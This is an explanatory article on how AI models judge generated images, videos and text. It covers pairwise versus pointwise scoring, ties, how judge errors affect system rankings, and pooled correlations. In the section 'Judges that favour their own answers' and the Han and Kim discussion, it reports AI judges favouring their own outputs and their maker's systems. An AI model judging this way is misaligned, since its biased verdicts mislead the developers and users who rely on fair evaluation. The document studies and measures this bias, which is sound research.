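The judging format changes the result even when the model and the pictures stay the same. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, tested both formats on pairs of generated images and videos for which people had already chosen the better one. The results for Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, were as follows:

| Test | Task | Accuracy with pointwise scoring | Accuracy with pairwise comparison |
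|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | Image generation | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | Image editing | 73.4% | 83.9% |
| EditScore-Bench | Image editing | 58.3% | 83.7% |
| GenAI-Bench | Video generation | 62.0% | 73.3% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Video generation | 57.0% | 61.5% |

Two other open models, GLM 4.6V Flash and InternVL 3.5 8B, also improved on every test given in both formats. The only exception in the study was UnifiedReward, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained specifically as a judge, which fell from 75.0% to 73.3% on EditScore-Bench but improved on the other four tests. Its gains on images were small, so training may already have made its scoring more consistent.

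Li, Qu and colleagues emphasise that open models comparing pairs beat the leading proprietary models. On EditScore-Bench, GLM 4.6V Flash reached 87.2% by comparing pairs, while GPT-5 reached 75.5% by scoring outputs one at a time. GPT-5 would probably also have improved if it had compared pairs, so the result is evidence for pairwise comparison but doesn't show whether the small models are better judges.

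Pairwise comparison was also more repeatable than pointwise scoring. The researchers ran Qwen3-VL 8B five times on the same inputs and calculated Krippendorff's alpha over the runs. They first converted the pointwise scores into choices, so that a change in score counted only if it changed the choice. Alpha rose from 0.73 with pointwise scoring to 0.86 with pairwise comparison on GenAI-Bench, and from 0.58 to 0.71 on EditScore-Bench.

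The study's best-known result compares system-level rankings of seven image editors with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. The Spearman correlation was 0.36 when the ranking came from pointwise scores and 0.86 when it came from pairwise comparisons.

This is weaker evidence for the format than the accuracy figures, because the judge changed too. GPT-4.1 gave the pointwise scores, most of which came from earlier papers, and Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons. There were also only seven systems, and two unrelated rankings of seven would reach a correlation of 0.36 about a fifth of the time. Two editors account for more than half of the improvement. Nano Banana, first on LMArena, rose from fourth by scores to first by comparisons, and Flux.1 Kontext, fourth on LMArena, rose from seventh to fifth.

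For their own leaderboard, the researchers used the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, which matched human choices on 68.0% of pairs. Its ranking correlated with LMArena's at 0.87 on basic edits, 0.80 on edits that require reasoning and 0.50 on pictures that combine several reference images. They attribute the lower correlation on combined pictures to LMArena's simpler prompts, which is plausible because the model matched human choices almost as often on these tasks (66.3%) as on basic edits (68.1%).

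People find scoring harder as well. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored and compared the same paintings, and they agreed with one another more when comparing. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark*, a similar study with eight experts, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that rankings derived from the experts' scores matched the same experts' direct comparisons poorly. A judge with low accuracy against human scores may therefore be failing to match scores that the scorers themselves would contradict in a direct comparison.

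### What happens to ties

Ties may explain some of the gain from pairwise comparison. A model that bunches its scores often gives both items in a pair the same score, and a tie can't match a human's choice between them. This may be why Qwen3-VL 8B's pointwise accuracy on image generation was only 49.1%, which looks no better than chance.

Li, Qu and colleagues measured the effect of ties by offering the judge a tie option on GenAI-Bench. On pairs where people had named a winner, the judge picked the winner about 55% of the time and the loser about 6%, and called a tie on nearly 40%. Its accuracy on these pairs was 54.9% if ties count as errors, about 74% if they count as half right, and 89% if they are dropped.

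When the researchers removed the tie option, accuracy was 83.9%. If the judge's other choices stayed the same, it must have resolved about three-quarters of the former ties correctly, so the tie option had been masking usable preferences. Forbidding ties makes sense when the aim is to find a winner, but it removes some information, because the judge had called a tie on 65% of the pairs that people considered tied.

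*GenArena* recovers some of this by asking the judge twice, with the pictures in opposite orders. If the judge picks a different picture each time, the pair becomes a tie and each system gets half a win. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives half a win for a split verdict. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) treats opposite verdicts as a tie, but if the judge names a winner in one order and a tie in the other, the winner stands. For aesthetic scores, it calls two images tied if their scores are within 3.5 points out of 100.

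Swapping the order of the pictures doesn't remove all the guesswork. A judge that guesses at random will pick the same picture both times on half of the pairs, and those guesses count as full wins. The rate of matching verdicts is also hard to interpret once the judge can call ties, because a judge that called everything a tie would be perfectly consistent. *mimeo* (2026), which uses text judges, warns against comparing this rate with 50% when ties are allowed.

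The rule for ties can reverse a ranking of judges. The table shows the accuracies of the four judges that Gao and colleagues tested on code, for pairs where the human voter named a winner. The middle column is calculated from their published counts.

| Judge | Ties count as errors | Ties count as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.4% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
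| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 62.3% | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6% | 65.5% | 67.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from last place to first because it was the only judge that often called ties. Its lead in the last column is too small to be meaningful. Dropping ties also rewards a judge for skipping difficult pairs, so accuracy should be reported with coverage, the share of pairs on which the judge named a winner. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coverage was 88% on code and 94% on pictures.

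Whether it is fair to count ties as errors depends on how well the judge's ties pick out difficult pairs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged from pictures, it declined to name a winner on 24% of the pairs where the voter had also declined, and on 6% of the others. When it judged from code alone, the figures were 17% and 12%. Its ties were therefore a fairly useful sign of a difficult pair with pictures, but a poor one with code.

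### Naming both the best and the worst picture

A test can also demand several correct choices at once. The *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* has 400 tasks, each a set of about three artworks, photographs or illustrations with similar subjects, for a total of 1,195 images. Ten experts judged each set to establish the best and worst images. Feng and colleagues tested 20 multimodal models and six specialised models that score visual quality. A model passed a task only if it correctly named both the best and the worst image in each of three random orderings of the set.

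The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 26.5% of the tasks. Human experts achieved 68.9%.

This criterion is much stricter than pairwise accuracy. In a set of three, naming the best and the worst determines the whole order. A judge that swaps the top two pictures fails the task, even though it orders two of the three pairs correctly. Random guessing would succeed one time in six on a single presentation, and one time in 216 on all three presentations.

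Requiring a model to succeed in all three orders lowers the figure further, by an amount that depends on how its mistakes are distributed. If a model had the same chance of success on every task and each presentation were independent, a pass rate of 26.5% would mean that it succeeded on about 64% of single presentations, since 0.64³ is about 0.26. If it always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, its single-presentation rate would also be 26.5%. The actual rate is probably between the two, because Feng and colleagues found that the models' choices were sensitive to the order of the images.

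The gap of 42 points between models and experts therefore reflects both differences in taste and inconsistency. If the experts ranked each set only once, the gap also overstates the difference, because the models had to be right three times. It would then be fairer to compare the experts with the models' single-presentation rate, which for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could be anywhere from 26.5% to about 75%. The 26.5% is still the relevant figure for someone who needs the same correct answer however the pictures are arranged.

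## Why weak agreement on items can still give the right ranking of systems

A model that fails most of the tasks in the *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* would be a poor contest judge, but it might still rank image generators correctly if its mistakes don't favour any of them.

### How random errors cancel

Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on a share w of the items, with no ties. A judge sees the same items and gives the opposite verdict on a share e of them. Suppose also that these errors are random, in the sense that the judge is as likely to flip a verdict for X as a verdict for Y. It then picks X where people picked X and it made no error, and where people picked Y and it did:

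judge's win rate for X = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e

Subtracting one half from both sides and rearranging gives

judge's win rate for X − ½ = (1 − 2e)(w − ½)

Random errors therefore multiply X's lead by 1 − 2e. This factor is positive when e is below one half, so with enough items, any judge that does better than a coin flip will put X first.

If w = 0.6, people prefer X on 60 of 100 items and Y on 40. With e = 0.4, the judge flips 24 of X's wins and 16 of Y's, which leaves X with 36 + 16 = 52 wins. The judge agrees with people on only 60% of the items, and its kappa is 0.19, but it still ranks X first.

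The judge needs a much larger test than people do. Human verdicts on about 65 randomly chosen items would put X ahead with 95% probability, while the judge would need about 1,700 items, or 26 times as many. Its lead for X is a fifth as large, and the number of items needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the lead. The table shows how the number rises with the judge's error rate when people prefer X on 60% of items.

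| Verdicts flipped | Kappa | Judge's win rate for X | Items for a 95% chance of the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% | 65 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 58% | 100 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 56% | 190 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 54% | 420 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 52% | 1,700 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 51% | 6,800 |

The same reasoning applies to a longer list of systems if the judge compares every pair equally often and makes random errors at the same rate on each. All the win rates then move towards one half by the same proportion, so the order stays the same. But systems with similar win rates become very hard to separate. If people prefer X on only 51% of items, a judge that flips 40% of verdicts needs about 170,000 items to detect that preference.

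### Errors that lean towards one system

Now suppose a judge turns a quarter of X's wins into wins for Y and makes no other mistakes. Out of 100 items, X keeps 45 of its 60 wins and Y rises from 40 to 55. This judge agrees with people on 85% of the items, with a kappa of 0.71, but it ranks Y first. Testing more items would only make the wrong result look more certain.

The order depends on the net number of verdicts that move from one system to the other. The random judge took 24 wins from X and gave it 16, a net loss of eight, but X stayed ahead because it had started with ten wins more than 50. The leaning judge took 15 wins from X, enough to reverse the order. High agreement guarantees the right order only if the judge's disagreements are fewer than X's wins above 50. That takes more than 90% agreement when people prefer X on 60% of items, and more than 99% when they prefer it on 51%.

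To test whether a judge leans toward one system, a developer should compare the share of each system's wins that the judge flips. The number of flips in each direction is not a good test, because random errors also take more wins from the better system, which has more to lose. The random judge flips 40% of X's wins and 40% of Y's, while the leaning judge flips 25% of X's wins and none of Y's.

Predictable errors on single items can also cancel out in a ranking. Suppose a judge always overrates pictures with saturated colours. If all the generators produce equally saturated pictures, this preference gives none of them an advantage. But if one generator's pictures are more saturated, the judge will systematically favour it. A judge that ranked one set of generators correctly may therefore fail on another set.

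### Low agreement with an accurate order

Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from models that judge text. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Eight open-weight models each judged about 25,000 of these comparisons, which covered 55 language models, with each of the 55 appearing in about 900 comparisons per judge. Kargi and Salinas then computed Bradley–Terry ratings separately from each judge's verdicts and from the human votes.

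| Judge | Agreement when both name a winner | Kappa, ties included | Spearman's rho, 55 models | Average rating error (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 73.0% | 0.147 | 0.868 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.5% | 0.162 | 0.968 | 27.5 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 71.9% | 0.169 | 0.926 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.2% | 0.182 | 0.943 | 63.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.8% | 0.185 | 0.956 | 34.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.1% | 0.200 | 0.968 | 47.4 |
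| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 76.2% | 0.230 | 0.976 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 0.231 | 0.967 | 46.0 |

Ties explain part of the gap between a kappa of 0.2 and a rho of 0.97. Voters called a tie in about 40% of comparisons, while the judges' tie rates ranged from 13% to 47%. When the voter and the judge both named a winner, they disagreed about a quarter of the time, and kappa was between 0.44 and 0.55. Single human votes are also noisy, which lowers agreement even for a good judge. Despite these disagreements, the judges ranked the 55 models in nearly the same order as the voters did.

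The result was less consistent on other data. On a newer set of Arena votes, GPT-OSS-20B reached a rho of 0.90 despite a kappa of 0.06, while Llama-3.3-70B's rho fell to 0.75. On votes from a French-language site, seven of the judges had correlations between 0.72 and 0.85.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *HandWorldBench*, which tested eleven models that generate videos of hands manipulating objects. In the human study, 153 people made 20,244 choices across 2,911 pairs of videos, each about either overall performance or one of six dimensions, such as physical consistency. For overall performance, the benchmark's automatic score agreed with people on 81.7% of pairs, and its ranking of the models had a rho of 0.964 with the human ranking. Two rankings that differed by four swaps of neighbouring models would have the same rho. Across the six dimensions, pairwise agreement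 ranged from 76.9% to 84.1% and rho from 0.934 to 0.991.

The overall score only partly reflects a model's judgment, because just seven of its 17 metrics come from Qwen3.5-9B, a multimodal model that answers fixed questions about each video. Many of the others are direct measurements, such as how closely the hands follow a reference path. However, two of the six dimensions, instruction following and temporal coherence, use only Qwen's metrics, and their results fall within the same ranges.

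The number of choices works out to about one per pair for each question, so the 81.7% measures agreement with a single person. The judge's true error rate is probably lower than 18.3%, so there may be less noise to average away than the figure suggests. The models were also easy to tell apart at the bottom of the ranking, where the last scored 34.4 out of 100 and the next 42.6, but three models in the middle were within half a point of one another.

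### Right order, wrong distances

Kargi and Salinas found that all eight judges tended to rate weak models too low and strong models too high. Random errors should have the opposite effect, because they pull win rates towards one half and so bring the judge's ratings closer together than the human ones. The average error of 63 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 would turn an even match into a predicted win rate of 59%. Gemma4-26B-A4B ranked the models most accurately of the eight judges but had the second-largest rating error.

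They attribute the stretching to how the ratings count narrow wins. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the standard method then counted any difference between the averages as a full win. The typical difference was about 0.6 points between two of the strongest models and 1.5 between a strong model and a weak one. A judge that consistently detects a slight advantage will give the slightly better model most of the wins, whereas human voters would split their votes or call a tie.

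Their correction, Soft-Elo, replaces each full win with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

Here s is the difference between the two scores, and β is fitted to human votes on other models so that p reflects how often voters agree with the judge at that difference. For Qwen3.5-27B, β was 0.60, so a lead of 0.6 points counts as 0.59 of a win, 1.5 points as 0.71, and four points as 0.92.

Averaged over the eight judges, Soft-Elo reduced the rating error from 45.9 to 17.9 points. No judge's rho changed by more than 0.012.

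The correction works only if the voter is more likely to agree when the scores differ more. On the French data, this was barely true for the two Qwen judges. Soft-Elo still reduced their rating errors by pulling all the ratings closer together, but it made the ranking worse. Rho fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.81 to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B also changed its winner on 46.8% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

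Leaderboards usually attach a margin of error to each rating by resampling the comparisons. This captures random noise but misses any error that recurs in every sample. Kargi and Salinas used split conformal prediction instead. They measured how far the judge's ratings were from the human ones for 27 of the models, then set the margins wide enough to cover about 90% of such errors for new models. With Soft-Elo, the intervals were typically 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. The margins are also specific to the data. When the researchers reused the margins from the original votes, only 71% of intervals on the newer Arena data and 82% on the French data contained the human rating.

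### When a different judge changes the ranking

A systematic error can be much larger than the published margin of error. Kargi and Salinas point out that Gemini-2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark for written answers, was 79% with one judge and 49% with another. The change of judge moved it from second place to eighth, although the stated margins were 2 and 2.5 points.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how common this is. Before collecting the main data, they registered a prediction that judges would agree poorly with people on single verdicts (a median kappa below 0.6) but rank systems well (a median tau above 0.8). Five models then judged 4,000 text comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with each pair of answers presented in both orders. The answers came from nine language models, and each comparison included a human vote for one of the two.

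The prediction was right about kappa, which had a median of 0.22, but wrong about tau, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 with a median of 0.67. The last three columns of the table show how many percentage points higher or lower the judge scored each company's systems than voters did, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Pairs of systems in the human order, of 36 | Anthropic's systems | Google's systems | OpenAI's systems |
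|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 30 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 30 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 34 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 21 | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 34 | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |

Tau alone can't show whether the judges' errors were biased. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same agreement rates but purely random errors, and each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. With nine systems and 4,000 comparisons, tau can vary a lot by chance.

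Voters had a statistically significant preference on 23 pairs of systems. Luna also had a significant preference on 14 of these, but on seven of the 14 it preferred the other system. Random errors shrink a lead without reversing it, so they should produce less than one significant reversal in 23 pairs. Luna's errors must therefore favor some systems over others. This may not be true of the model in general, because it ran with reasoning turned off. Opus and Sonnet had two significant reversals each, and Haiku and Flash-Lite had one each, on the same pair.

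Haiku and Flash-Lite also scored the companies' systems quite differently from the voters, but their errors did little harm to the ranking because they exaggerated the voters' order, which had the four systems from Google and OpenAI at the top and Anthropic's three at the bottom. This resembles the stretching that Kargi and Salinas found. The exaggeration also makes Flash-Lite's 15.5 points for Google weak evidence that it favours its own maker, since Haiku, which Anthropic makes, gave Google's systems 12.6 points.

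Opus, Sonnet and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems more than the voters did. Opus and Sonnet ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh. Random errors may explain part of Luna's 24.5 points, because they pull all win rates towards one half, which raises those of the lowest-ranked systems. None of this shows that the voters were right, since larger models may give more weight to correctness than casual voters do. Han and Kim raise this possibility but could not test it.

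They also measured how many verdicts each judge needed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably, using 23 pairs where voters preferred one system by at least 60 to 40. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. Eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to reproduce the preference on six pairs, Opus on eight and Luna on 16. Some of these failures could come from random error, since a judge that flips 40% of verdicts would need about 1,700 to detect a 60–40 preference, but more verdicts would not correct the significant reversals.

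Adding a second judge helped mainly by filtering out Luna. When Han and Kim accepted a result only if Haiku and Luna both found it, seven of the eight remaining results were right, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no result. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree changed nothing, because they were right on the same 22 pairs and wrong on the same one. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone. A majority vote also can't correct errors that all five judges share, such as scoring the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

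### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge is most likely to be biased when it ranks its own output. Arena, the company that runs the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) that language models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose those answers. At that rate, a model whose answers won 40% of comparisons with human voters would win 68% when judging itself, which would change its record from losing to clearly winning.

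The analysis covered twelve judges and 1,460 English text comparisons. According to Han and Kim's summary, most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of closely related models. The judges also agreed with one another far more than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Twelve independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake, so most of the remaining 39.4% must come from preferences that the judges share or from unusual votes, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell which.

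*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured self-preference in rankings of medical answers, also text-only. Eight judges each ranked answers from eight models, and they ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Five of the models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so self-preference of this size could lift a model from the bottom of that group almost to the top if it were the only judge.

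Using all the ranked models as judges reduces the effect of self-preference. With eight judges, a model's own ranking counts for one eighth of its average, which cuts its bonus to about 0.15 positions, and the other models get a bonus too. But this doesn't remove a preference for related models, which would help a company with several models in the ranking.

An early study of images found a similar bias towards related systems. Yang and Lin (2024), in *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, had several models judge whether pictures suited sections of Wikipedia articles. Human assessors had already graded the same 9,818 text-picture pairs as irrelevant, related or relevant. They used both sets of grades to rank 16 image search systems.

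GPT-4V's kappa with the assessors was only 0.08, but its ranking of the systems correlated with the human ranking at a tau of 0.40 or 0.50, depending on the measure of search quality. The smaller LLaVA-7b had a kappa of −0.003, no better than chance, but its taus were 0.40 and 0.48. One reason kappa can be so much lower is that it falls when a judge uses different cutoffs between grades. Yang and Lin converted the models' scores from 1 to 100 into grades with fixed cutoffs, so a model could put pictures in a sensible order and still give many of them the wrong grade.

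A tau of 0.40 is still a poor result for a ranking, because it means 36 of the 120 pairs of systems were in the wrong order. Part of the reason was a bias towards systems built on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. On average, humans graded the CLIP-based systems about 11% lower than the others, while GPT-4V graded them nearly twice as high as the others. Yang and Lin suggest that the judges may themselves use CLIP to represent images.

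### Errors on close and distant pairs

Even if neither judge favours a particular system or family, two judges that agree with people equally often can produce different rankings if they make their mistakes on different pairs. Suppose people compare systems A, B and C on 100 prompts per pair. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 60 times, and A beats C 69 times, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Two judges each reverse 90 of the 300 verdicts, so both agree with people 70% of the time.

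The first judge flips 45 verdicts at random in each of the two close pairs. A now beats B 51 times and B beats C 51 times, while A still beats C 69 times. The totals are 120 wins for A, 100 for B and 80 for C, which is the right order. The second judge flips 90 of the 100 verdicts between A and C. A now beats C only 35 times, and the totals are 95 for A, 100 for B and 105 for C, which is the reverse of the right order.

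Random errors barely change the win rate between two closely matched systems because it is already near 50%. Flipping 40% of verdicts at random lowers a win rate of 52% by less than two points, but lowers a win rate of 95% by 36 points.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) simulated this effect with many items. All the simulated judges agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in how concentrated their errors were on distant pairs. The more concentrated the errors were on those pairs, the worse the judge's ranking matched the true one. The effect also appeared, though it was smaller, when judges guessed on close pairs instead of disagreeing with people. It shrank as overall agreement rose, so the location of errors matters most for judges that agree least with people.

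Six real language models then ranked 200 school texts by readability and 200 student essays by quality. When the two school texts in a pair swapped positions, Gemma-3-4B chose the same text on only 22% of pairs, while GPT-5.4-nano did so on 78%. Yet their rankings matched the human one about equally well, with rhos of 0.68 and 0.69. Contradictory verdicts on a pair counted as a tie, and Gemma's remaining verdicts, mostly on pairs further apart in readability, were enough to recover much of the order.

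Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the most distant quarter of pairs, 0.56 with consistency on all pairs and 0.25 with consistency on the closest quarter. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and the sample is small, with twelve data points from six models. Consistency also differs from agreement with people, although the simulation supports the same conclusion for both.

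Brocai and Becker conclude that developers should evaluate judges mainly on distant pairs, where errors do the most harm. This is good advice for ranking systems that differ widely, but it is less useful for a leaderboard of the best image generators, where most of the pairs that matter are close. Even an unbiased judge needs a very large number of comparisons to rank close pairs, and a small bias can decide which system comes first.

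## How differences between categories inflate a pooled correlation

Averaging over many pictures can produce the right ranking of systems even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Ranking the pictures themselves doesn't benefit from this averaging, and when they come from several categories, a high pooled correlation can hide how badly a judge ranks pictures within a category.

Suppose a test contains three portraits, three landscapes and three photographs of food. People rank all nine from 1, the best, to 9, the worst, and so does a judge:

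| | Portraits | Landscapes | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's ranks | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Judge's ranks | 3, 2, 1 | 6, 5, 4 | 9, 8, 7 |

Suppose people and a model judge each rank nine pictures, three from each of three categories. Both rank the categories in the same order, with no overlap between them, but the judge reverses the people's order within each category. Two pictures in each category are then two places out, so Σd² is 3 × 8 = 24, and the pooled rho is 1 − 144/720, or 0.80. That would count as strong in many validation studies, but rho within every category is −1, and the judge would give the portrait prize to the portrait that people ranked last.

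Pairwise accuracy also hides the problem. Of the 36 pairs, 27 combine pictures from different categories. The judge gets all of these right and the other nine wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. As long as the judge puts the three categories in the right order, rho cannot fall below 0.80, and a judge that guessed at random within each category would average 0.90.

### Simpson's paradox and the ecological fallacy

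The nine pictures are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The statistician Edward Simpson wrote about it in 1951.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. The sociologist William Robinson made it famous in 1950 with US census data. States with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, yet immigrants were less likely than other residents to be literate. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

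In the picture test, the average ranks of the three categories are 2, 5 and 8 for both people and the judge, so the averages correlate perfectly. It would be an ecological fallacy to conclude from those averages that the judge can rank portraits. Drawing the same conclusion from the pooled rho of 0.80 is a closely related mistake, because most of that correlation comes from differences between the category averages.

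### Splitting a correlation into two parts

A picture's distance from the overall average is the sum of two distances, one from the overall average to its category's average and one from there to the picture's own score. A pooled correlation splits in the same way:

r = √(BₕBⱼ) × r_between + √((1 − Bₕ)(1 − Bⱼ)) × r_within

Bₕ is the share of the variance in the human scores that lies between categories, and Bⱼ is the same share for the judge. r_between is the correlation between the human and judge category averages, weighted by category size. r_within is the correlation between the human and judge scores after subtracting each category's average from its scores.

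For the ranks 1 to 9, the squared distances from the overall average add up to 60. Differences between categories account for 54 of that, or 90%, in both the human and the judge rankings. The correlation of 1 between categories therefore gets a weight of 0.9 and the correlation of −1 within categories gets only 0.1, so the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.80.

Even a judge that didn't distinguish between pictures in the same category could have a high pooled correlation. If it gave every portrait one score, every landscape a lower score and every food picture a lower score still, in equal steps, its pooled correlation would be √0.9, or about 0.95.

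Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. If a judge ranked the pictures perfectly within each category but put food first and portraits last, the pooled correlation would be −0.80. A milder version occurs in machine translation. Wei (2019) notes in *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* that the automatic metric BLEU correlated better with human judgments when researchers left out rule-based translation systems, which BLEU assesses poorly.

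### Choosing the best of four answers

The effect matters most when a judge must choose among several outputs for the same prompt, such as four pictures of which a user will see one. Each prompt is then a category. Landesberg (2026) measured this effect for a text judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four answers to each from Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference scores.

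The pooled correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, when a random choice among four would pick it about 25% of the time. Landesberg also calculated recovery, which compares the judge's choices with two extremes:

recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best choices − quality of random choices)

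Recovery was 21.0%, so choosing with the judge achieved about a fifth of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved.

Differences between prompts, which have no bearing on the choice between answers to the same prompt, made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Some prompts got worse answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected this.

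The within-prompt part contributed little to the pooled correlation. In the formula, its weight is √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22, so a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 adds just 0.06. The other 0.41 must come from differences between prompts. Their weight is √(0.74 × 0.81), or 0.77, so the correlation between prompt averages is about 0.53. That value is plausible, so the published figures are consistent with each other. The pooled correlation would still have been 0.41 if the judge had been no better than chance at ordering answers to the same prompt, and only 0.63 if the within-prompt correlation had been perfect.

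GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave the same score to 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers shared the top score, so the final choice was partly random. Landesberg shows that if quality and errors followed normal distributions and there were no ties, recovery would equal the within-prompt correlation, or 27% here. Actual recovery was 21%, and ties probably explain much of the difference.

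Recalibrating the scores doesn't improve the choices based on them. Landesberg adjusted five judges' scores to fit the reference scale, using a method that never reverses the order of two scores. The pooled correlations rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

### Does the result hold for other judges?

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

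| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The pooled correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge, but it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did. The within-prompt correlation gave a slightly different order. On a single dataset, a pooled correlation may therefore be a fair guide to which judge is better, even though it overstates how well each one chooses.

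The gap was smaller on a set of 512 mathematics problems, where the reference was whether each answer was correct. Only 30% of the variance in the reference came from differences between problems, and the pooled correlation was 0.38, compared with 0.30 within problems. The formula predicts a smaller gap when differences between problems have less weight.

The main study's reference scores were stored with the data, and Landesberg doesn't say whether people or a model assigned them. The earlier *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also took prompts from Chatbot Arena and answers from the same Llama set-ups, and it used GPT-5's scores as the reference. If the main study used those same scores, GPT-5.2's large lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5, although GPT-5's own correlation of 0.47 would then be surprisingly low. The figures are therefore better evidence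 of how pooling works than of how well model judges match people.

A within-prompt correlation can also be inflated if every prompt has one obviously bad output. In Landesberg's study, each prompt had a fifth answer that a model wrote to be deliberately unhelpful. Including it raised the pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the other four answers. In the meme study, the meme without text in each group of six probably had the same effect.

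### Comparing answers in pairs

Landesberg then tested whether GPT-5 could tell apart answers it had scored equally. The test showed GPT-5 both answers together for each of 7,000 pairs and asked it to name the better one or call a tie. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs with tied scores but no tie in the reference, GPT-5 nearly always named a winner, and it was right 78.5% of the time.

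These recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, so they aren't comparable with the 21.0% for choosing among four. In 500 of the pairs, one answer was deliberately bad, which raised both figures.

The advantage of comparing pairs disappeared in a small test with four answers per prompt, where the judge compared all six pairs. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with pairs and 26.2% with scores over 100 prompts. GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8% over 40 prompts. The two tests must differ in some important way that Landesberg doesn't explain, because GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% from the main study. Comparing pairs is a promising remedy for ties, but a developer who needs the best of four answers should test it on sets of four.

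### Three ways to group the scores

Machine translation researchers have argued about pooling for years. They test automatic metrics by having several systems translate the same texts and comparing each metric's scores with human scores. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes three ways to calculate the correlation on single translations. Researchers can pool all the scores, or they can calculate a separate correlation for each source text or each translation system and average the results. The organisers of WMT, the field's main conference, long grouped scores by source text, but they pooled them in 2021, used all three methods in 2022 and returned to pooling in 2023.

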